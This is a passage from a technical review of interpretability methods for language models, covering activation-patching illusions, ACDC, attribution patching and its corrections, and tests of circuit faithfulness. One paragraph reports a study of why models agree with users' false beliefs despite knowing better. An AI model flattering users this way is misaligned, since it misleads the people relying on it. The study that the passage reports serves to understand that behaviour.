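| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the name movers' queries ignore it.)

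The MLP direction's effect depends heavily on its disconnected part, while the residual stream direction's does not. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might contain two useful signals that normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely, partly because they also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where all updates to a position meet, and checking how other components write to and read from the direction.

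### The link to fact editing

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could change the model's answer from one city to another, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation.

This kind of patch closely resembles a ROME edit, which changes one MLP output matrix from W to W + abᵀ. For neuron activations x, the edited layer adds (b · x)a to its usual output. A patch along v adds a multiple of Wv, and the multiple depends on v · x. Because W maps the disconnected part of v to zero, that part can be chosen to best detect the subject, as b is in ROME. The rest of v determines Wv, the vector that the patch scales and adds to the layer's output.

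To approximate ROME, Makelov and colleagues removed the limit on v's length and replaced the source activation with zero. In layers 20 to 35, this version closely matched ROME in how much it affected the new answer and disturbed the layer's other outputs. When they removed the disconnected part, the new answer gained almost no probability (all rewrite scores were below 0.001). Conversely, they proved that for every patch along a single direction, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token.

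This may explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME works in almost any layer. The edit can use a dormant direction, so the layer need not have stored the original fact. The evidence is less direct around layer 18, where ROME generalised best, because the closest match starts slightly above that layer.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that natural activations usually vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful representation can have a disconnected part.

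They support this with a small network from the original study. For an input x, its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The third value therefore carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third value gives the correct output, 5. But removing the disconnected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives only 1.8, so the test makes the faithful direction look illusory.

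The result depends on the length of the vector, which is about 0.45. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to length 1 to strengthen their objection, but a patch with the rescaled vector gives 5, so the faithful direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling leaves the same vector. A network with a single output therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had also acknowledged that the labels in this network are artificial, since rotating its hidden coordinates can make the misleading direction the faithful one.

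The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction switched 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything, since they had reached about 85% on a different task in Alpaca. They also point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of almost half is still large for one component, because three such components together could change the answer.

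In their factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to learn to return the source prompt's answer and would probably fail on other facts. This makes the factual recall result weaker evidence about DAS, because the method's developers would train a direction on many examples and test it on new ones.

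In their own experiments on indirect objects, Wu and colleagues found a direction that switched 70% of answers in the residual stream after layer 8 but only 4% in that layer's MLP. Both groups therefore agree that the model does not mainly represent the name's position in this MLP, but they disagree about whether a method that shifts the logits there has produced a false discovery or just a weak result.

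### Activations outside the normal range

The diagonal patch produced (0, 1), an activation that neither run contained. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows why partial patches easily do this. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Enough patches of this kind must produce some activations outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

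The researchers also tried adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance between patched and natural activations without lowering accuracy. The researchers stress that a smaller distance does not guarantee that the patch avoids normally inactive parts of the model.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, also uses distance as a warning sign. It flags a patched activation as a likely false result if the activation is far from the natural ones and has a large effect, but a genuine result can have a large effect too.

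*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) suggests that distance is a poor guide. The researchers added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to unusual activations. Turning them off showed which successful patches depended on them.

On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than guessing at telling patches that worked through a hidden pathway from patches that worked normally. The hidden-pathway patch should have the larger distance, but it did in only 21 to 46% of pairs. Another measure, the kind used in *reward-lens*, gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

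The researchers got better results from a test that limited each later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. When a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, this test ranked the pairs correctly 82 to 100% of the time on average. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

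DAS was especially likely to find the added pathways. When the researchers trained it on models with added pathways that visibly affected individual neurons, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. Searching for the most effective direction can therefore favour a pathway the model does not normally use.

The problem seemed rare in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard patches, including those found by DAS, depended strongly on neurons outside their normal range. No successful patch of the whole residual stream at one position did so in any model or task. The researchers then prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the largest direction of variation and the original DAS direction excluded, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, never depending strongly on neurons outside their normal range. This supports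 Wu and colleagues' view that success in an unexpected direction can reflect a genuine signal.

The rate was higher in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes in the same restricted search on subject-verb agreement depended on neurons outside their range. The researchers could not confirm that these were false results, because later layers may have reacted to the limits on the neurons. The low rates in the other models could also be too low, because the check misses some kinds of cases. In the models with added pathways, it caught 80 to 94% of cases involving individual neurons, but at most 2.6% of those involving unusual combinations.

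## Attribution patching and automatic circuit search

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for every component on every pair of prompts. This is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But the same model has about 32,000 connections, because each head and MLP layer feeds all later ones and a head receives its queries, keys and values separately. For neurons, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, with each neuron counted once per token position.

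In 2023 researchers tried to reduce this work by automating the search for circuits and by estimating the results of patching from gradients.

### ACDC: cutting connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the previously manual search for circuits. It takes a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ.

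1. Start with the whole model and work backwards from the output.
2. At each component, take the incoming connections one at a time. Replace what the connection carries with its value from the corrupted run.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the new output. If it has risen by less than τ, keep the cut. Otherwise restore the connection.
4. Continue to the input. The connections that remain are the circuit.

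ACDC leaves all earlier cuts in place during each test. If two connections do the same job, cutting the first changes little, so ACDC removes it. The second is then necessary, so ACDC keeps it. The order of the tests therefore decides which of the two appears in the circuit, and Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment that the order affected the result.

ACDC's best-known success was on a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied by hand in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). In this task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the circuit they found, attention heads in the middle layers pick up the start year, and the last MLP layers raise the probability of later years. The corrupted prompts use a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no completions.

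ACDC kept 68 connections for this task. All 68 are in the manual circuit, and they include all five of its component types. But Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of the manual circuit has 262 connections, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

On the indirect object task, ACDC took 8 minutes on one GPU and selected nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, it kept 443 connections, including some from these heads, but it also included several heads outside the manual circuit. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold, because cutting them increases the logit difference.

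The researchers measured the overlap with manual circuits by varying the threshold and computing the area under the ROC curve. The area is 1 if the method separates the circuit's connections perfectly from the others and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. In the docstring task in the table, a four-layer model without MLP layers has to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function.

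| Task | KL divergence, corrupted activations | Task's own metric, corrupted activations | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Indirect objects | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The results depend heavily on the metric and the replacement values, and no setting is always best. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did poorly when it used corrupted activations instead.

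A circuit can also closely match one found manually and still fail at the task. On the docstring task, the full model's logit difference was 0.48. ACDC found a circuit of 34 connections that closely resembled the manual one with 37, but their logit differences were −1.7 and −1.6, so on average both gave a wrong argument a higher logit than the correct one. A larger ACDC circuit with 258 connections reached 0.58.

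Conmy and colleagues also tested a gradient score adapted from research on pruning. With each task's own metric, it reached 0.71 on greater-than and 0.84 on indirect objects, well above ACDC's 0.46 and 0.59. The gradient score is the same as attribution patching, except that it takes absolute values and rescales the scores within each layer.

### Attribution patching: estimating every patch at once

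Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), starts from the idea that a patch is usually a small change to the model's computation. Let f(a) be the metric in the corrupted run when one component has activation a. Activation patching measures the difference between f(a clean) and f(a corrupted). If f were a straight line, its slope at the corrupted activation would be enough to calculate this difference:

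f(a clean) − f(a corrupted) ≈ (a clean − a corrupted) · ∇f(a corrupted)

An activation is usually a vector, so the dot product multiplies the change in each entry by the derivative for that entry and adds up the results.

The method is fast because a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivatives for every activation in the model. It needs one forward pass on the clean prompt, then one forward and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is roughly four forward passes. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation.

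The estimates can also be added within a layer. An MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because an earlier component's score already includes effects that pass through later components.

Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream. He recommends using it to explore, then running real patching on the components with the highest scores. A researcher who does this loses a little time to overestimates, but may never check a component whose effect is badly underestimated.

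### A failure on a curved function

Both kinds of error arise, for example, when the metric is the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), the corrupted activation is 0 and the clean activation is 6.

- **True effect:** σ(6) − σ(0) = 0.9975 − 0.5 = 0.4975.
- **Estimate from the corrupted side:** the slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, three times too high.
- **Estimate from the clean side:** the slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the estimate is about 0.015, more than thirty times too low.

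The curve is steep at 0 and almost flat at 6, so neither slope holds over the whole distance. Nanda's formula uses the gradient from the corrupted run to approximate denoising. Most of the later methods described here use the gradient from the clean run to approximate noising, so they are prone to the second error whenever the clean run lies on a flat part of the curve.

Averaging the slope over the line from 0 to 6 gives 0.0829, and multiplying that by 6 recovers the true effect of 0.4975. This method is called integrated gradients, and Dai and colleagues had used it to score neurons in BERT. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points. Five equally spaced points from 1.2 to 6 give an estimated effect of 0.35, and fifty give 0.48.

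### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For a connection from component u to component v:

score = (u corrupted − u clean) · gradient of the metric at the input of v

The input to v is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so all connections into v share one gradient, and a single backward pass is still enough. EAP ranks the connections by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

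EAP matched manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks (indirect objects, greater-than and docstring), while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. This is surprising because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out exactly. The approximation was poor on the docstring task, where EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in real patching effects.

The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take as a sign that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But with a correlation this weak, the slope would be about that low even if the two sets of scores had almost the same spread, so it may reflect noise more than a general overestimate. The clearest overestimates involved connections from the embeddings, possibly because a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

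EAP cannot use KL divergence from the clean output as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, where every gradient is therefore zero. Syed and colleagues used the tasks' own metrics instead. On the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections gave better results than EAP alone, and they recommend this combination.

### AtP\*: two repairs

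Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for components with large effects that attribution patching (AtP) underestimates. They found two common causes and fixed them in a version called AtP\*.

Like the sigmoid, the softmax that produces attention weights saturates, becoming flat at its extremes. If a head puts almost all its attention on one token in the clean run, a small change to its query or key has hardly any effect, but the corrupted query might move the attention elsewhere entirely. AtP\* therefore calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

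A component's direct effect can have the opposite sign from its effect through later layers, as happens with self-repair. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. For example, if the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, ten times too small.

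GradDrop corrects for cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, since blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose one later layer in a 12-layer model carries the whole indirect effect of −0.9. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking each of the other ten later or earlier layers gives 0.01, and blocking the component's own layer gives 0. The score is 1.1/11 = 0.1. It equals the true effect only because of the numbers chosen here, but the component no longer looks negligible.

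Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by each method's estimates, actually patched them in that order, and counted how many forward passes it took to find the ones with the largest true effects. AtP needed far fewer than methods that patch random subsets or fixed blocks of components. AtP\* improved on AtP, mostly by finding a small minority of components that AtP had ranked much too low. The test measured only the ranking, not how close the estimates were to the true effects.

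GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. They therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, they recommend the attention repair alone for heads and plain AtP for neurons. For whole layers, they suggest that ordinary patching may be better.

They also describe a way to check for missed components. A researcher sets aside the highest-scoring components, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the results for subsets with and without each component. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any component that was missed.

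### EAP-IG: averaging over blended prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on m blends of the two prompts:

embeddings in blend k = corrupted + (k/m)(clean − corrupted), for k = 1 to m

EAP-IG then uses the EAP formula with the gradient averaged over these runs. Five blends were enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP, regardless of the number of connections. Gradients of the KL divergence are not zero on blended prompts, so EAP-IG can use that metric too.

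EAP-IG blends the embeddings rather than the output of the component being scored. In a deep network, a component's activation may not move in a straight line as the embeddings change, so the guarantee of exactness in the sigmoid example does not apply to EAP-IG. Another method blends each component's own output instead. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well but took longer, since its running time grows with the number of layers.

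"Have Faith in Faithfulness" compared EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small by faithfulness instead of overlap. For each of six tasks, it selected circuits of different sizes and gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on all six tasks and clearly better on several. Circuits chosen by real patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both.

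Circuits from both methods shared most of their components with reference circuits that researchers had found by intervention, but the EAP circuits were less faithful. Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error mathematically. If δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, then:

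true effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, which takes only one more backward pass per component because it does not require calculating the whole matrix H. They also use the ratio of the second term to the first to flag estimates that may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

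They argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the curvature of the patched component. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network differed from that of the neuron alone by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that earlier fixes such as AtP\* are incomplete, although they did not include AtP\* in their comparison.

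The sigmoid example shows where the correction can fail. At the corrupted activation of 0, the second derivative is zero, so the warning ratio is also zero and the correction leaves the estimate at 1.5. At the clean activation of 6, the ratio is about 3, a clear warning, but the correction raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and apply the correction at each. Five steps from 0 to 6 give 0.508, close to the true 0.4975.

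The table shows their results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
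| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well in most of these cases, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. The correction also barely helped with factual recall. In Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction left an error of 40.7% on facts, and averaging the gradient over ten points on each head's own path left 40.6%. With enough points, that average should give the exact effect. Since two different methods left nearly the same large error, curvature is probably not its main cause.

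Correcting attribution patching's estimates can change which heads appear to matter. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, activation patching ranked head 11 in layer 4 7th in importance, but attribution patching ranked this head, one of Wang and colleagues' previous-token heads, only 27th. The corrected method ranked it 12th. It also recovered all 20 of the most important heads instead of 19.

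It is less clear how much the one-step correction reduces computation. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt, while actually patching the head takes one forward pass, which needs less computation and gives the exact answer. The correction takes much less computation than averaging gradients for each head separately, which they estimate would take about 25 days of processor time per task in an 8-billion-parameter model. But once attribution patching has produced a list of candidates, actual patching seems the better way to check individual heads.

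### Learning to search

ACDC and the gradient methods run a new search for each task. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to find circuits for many tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first narrows the model's 32,000 connections to 3,000. The trained network then removes connections in batches, or removes all those leaving one component, and receives a reward for making the circuit smaller while keeping its faithfulness at or above a target.

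Khadka trained it on four variants each of the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring-completion tasks, then tested it on seven other tasks. Without further training, it found circuits of 480 to 1,175 connections for these seven. For the tasks with a known circuit, it recovered most or all of the known components. Brief extra training on each task made the circuits smaller.

The table compares the smallest circuits that kept a faithfulness of about 0.9, based on KL divergence. The EAP-IG column uses scores for the logit difference, except on the greater-than task, where it uses scores for the probability difference. MechRL had extra training on the last three tasks.

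| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Indirect objects | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogisms | 108 | 3,000 | 290 |
| Capitals of countries | 113 (faithfulness only 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 |

ACDC usually found the smallest circuits, but it needed about 3,400 to 19,900 forward passes per task, compared with about 2,500 for MechRL. EAP-IG takes far less compute and works well when a few connections account for most of the behavior, as in the greater-than task. On the syllogism and capitals tasks, it fell just short of 0.9 even with all 3,000 candidates.

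Training MechRL took about 600,000 forward passes. It uses about 5,800 fewer passes per task than ACDC on average, so it would have to handle about 100 tasks to make up for its training, and it would return larger circuits. The extra training takes another 40,000 passes per task, more than ACDC needs in total. Khadka accepts that the method does not save computation and presents it as evidence that a search procedure can transfer between tasks.

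Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small could not be found until the candidate set included about 16,000 connections, half of the graph. A behaviour with a simple explanation in a two-layer model can be spread across many connections in a larger one.

### The models studied in 2026

Researchers now use these methods on models much larger than GPT-2 small, though most of these are still far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The task was to continue sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. The results show that the size of a circuit depends on the model as well as the task. To reach 85% faithfulness, the circuit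 had to include 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B, compared with 7 to 13% in the other three models.

Patching connections between heads still takes too much compute in larger models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines why models agree with users' false beliefs, using twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey used activation and attribution patching on single heads in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and patched connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Patching connections was not feasible in Llama-3.3-70B, so Pandey measured only the heads' direct effects on the output.

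Researchers have also applied these methods to models that control robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) changed the instructions given to two such models, for instance from "left" to "right", and patched the residual stream of the part that generates movements. Attribution patching closely matched activation patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Nanda had warned that the approximation is poor for whole residual streams, and these results suggest that the size of the error depends on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore used attribution patching to choose layers and activation patching to check them.

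## Testing whether a located circuit can be trusted

A circuit search returns a result for any set of prompts, so researchers need a separate test of whether the result is right. Most use faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. By this measure, Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the model's performance. Other studies have shown that these scores depend heavily on the ablation procedure, and that a circuit with a good score can fail stricter tests.

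### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They rescored the indirect object circuit with several procedures. The scores ranged from below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name, to above 100%, meaning that it favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does.

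Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over corrupted prompts. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure:

- **Connections instead of heads.** Ablating only the connections missing from the circuit gave much higher scores. When they also kept track of token positions, the median was well over 100%. This version matches the original claim most closely, because Wang and colleagues had described connections at particular positions.
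- **Activations from one other prompt instead of averages.** The scores were lower, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- **No separate token positions.** The scores were consistently lower when the researchers ignored the positions at which the circuit uses each head.
- **More corrupted prompts in the average.** The score rose steadily with the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template.

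A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt (75% and 200%) gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they averaged the percentages.

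Scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, so they are weak evidence about the circuit. But the middle half of the scores also spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One was the circuit for athletes' sports in Pythia-2.8b. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. Such activations support a wrong answer, whereas average activations reduce the model's answer to a guess among three sports. The Google DeepMind team was trying to find where recall happens, not a complete circuit, so this result does not refute its claim.

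### How the ablation changes the task

Even when researchers know exactly how a model works, the right circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt. Setting its activation to zero destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit under that method, but replacing the activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, which makes the connection unnecessary.

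This explains why ACDC seemed to do poorly on compiled transformers when it used corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with circuits that are correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared its results with the circuits that are correct for corrupted activations, they found that ACDC had recovered them perfectly. So did two other search methods, after the researchers adapted them to score connections.

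In the indirect object task, zero ablation also tests the components that make the model output a name at all. Mean ablation preserves the information that the output should be a name, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names. Neither method is wrong, but a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which one they used.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which components matter, but not what each computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both. The researcher writes a simple program and matches each step to a component. If the match is right, swapping a component's activation between two inputs that give the same result at that step should not affect the model's performance.

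Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and the output depends on whether at least one of them is. A third component, C, supposedly does not matter. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Compute A from another input with the same result at that step. The input (8, 0, 4) works, since 8 is also greater than 3. Replace its second and third numbers with random ones, because A should ignore them.
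3. Do the same for B with a separately chosen input, and compute C from a random input.
4. Run the rest of the network on these activations, and measure the loss on the reference input's label. Repeat this many times.

In a deeper network, the procedure continues from the output back to the first layer. In one experiment, a single run combined up to 51 inputs.

Redwood Research first tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. It scored 35%, where 100% is the model's normal performance. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several more paths through the first layer, which raised the score to 86%. Path patching later showed the same weakness in the standard account.

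The second model was a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the hypothesis, some heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while another checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis scored 88% when the researchers specified how the model computes one of these checks, 84% when they specified the other, and 72% when they specified both.

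These percentages are less impressive than they look, because 0% corresponds to the very high loss (4.30) from shuffling the model's confident answers among the inputs. A model that ignored the input and always gave "balanced" a 26% chance, its true share in the data, would score about 87%. However, accuracy under the most detailed hypothesis was 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the hypothesis captured part of what the model does.

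A wrong hypothesis can also pass the test. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can score higher by leaving out components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to see whether the score falls.

### Three statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

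- **Equivalence:** the circuit does better than the full model on about half of the inputs (40 to 60%).
- **Independence:** after the researchers ablate the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection changes the score more than removing most connections that the researchers added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained models.

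| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | None (identical) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, four-layer model | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

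The docstring result is unclear because the study's main table lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections could be distinguished from the random ones.

Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against a circuit. The test counts how often the circuit does better than the model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that was always slightly worse would fail. Among the trained models, only one circuit passed the independence test, and that pass is also weak evidence. It means only that the researchers detected no relation, and they did not measure how often the test misses one.

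The minimality results are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The greater-than result is consistent with the much smaller circuit that ACDC had found for that task.

The tests also revealed a problem with measuring a circuit's importance by ablating it. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing the whole model's. This did not happen with zero ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later saw the same pattern in the indirect object heads.

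### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

A faithful circuit may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks, many different circuits and explanations fit the same behaviour. An example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how this can happen. A network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

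| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

The network combines all six components with ⊕ ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Everything except x₂ cancels, so the output is always x₂. Component 1 alone gives this output. So do components 2 and 4 together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The two circuits share no components. The first suggests that the network copies x₂, while the second suggests that it reconstructs x₂ from two other values.

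The example also shows a weakness in testing minimality one component at a time. In the circuit of components 1, 2 and 3, removing any single component changes the output. But components 2 and 3 cancel each other out, so removing both leaves a perfectly faithful circuit.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that in language models, too, several circuits with little overlap can support the same task. These circuits may all be real routes to the answer, but a high faithfulness score shows only that one route is sufficient.

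A search can also return different circuits because its scores are noisy. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt in a set of indirect object prompts. Even these exact effects varied between prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which approximates them, added further variation, and the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often larger than its average.

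Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem. For example, if a connection has an average score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is 0.003. That is precise enough to distinguish the connection from one that scores zero, but not from one that scores 0.019. Connections near the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit by chance. Zhang and Wang also cite work by Méloux and colleagues that documents instability when the prompts or settings change.

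### The same task in different words

Some of the variation between prompts may be real, because a model can solve different versions of a task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version of a task, then scored it on the other versions. With LD for the average logit difference:

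faithfulness = (LD circuit − LD ablated) / (LD model − LD ablated)

Here "ablated" means every component has its activation from the corrupted prompt. The score is a ratio of logit differences, so unlike an accuracy, it can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

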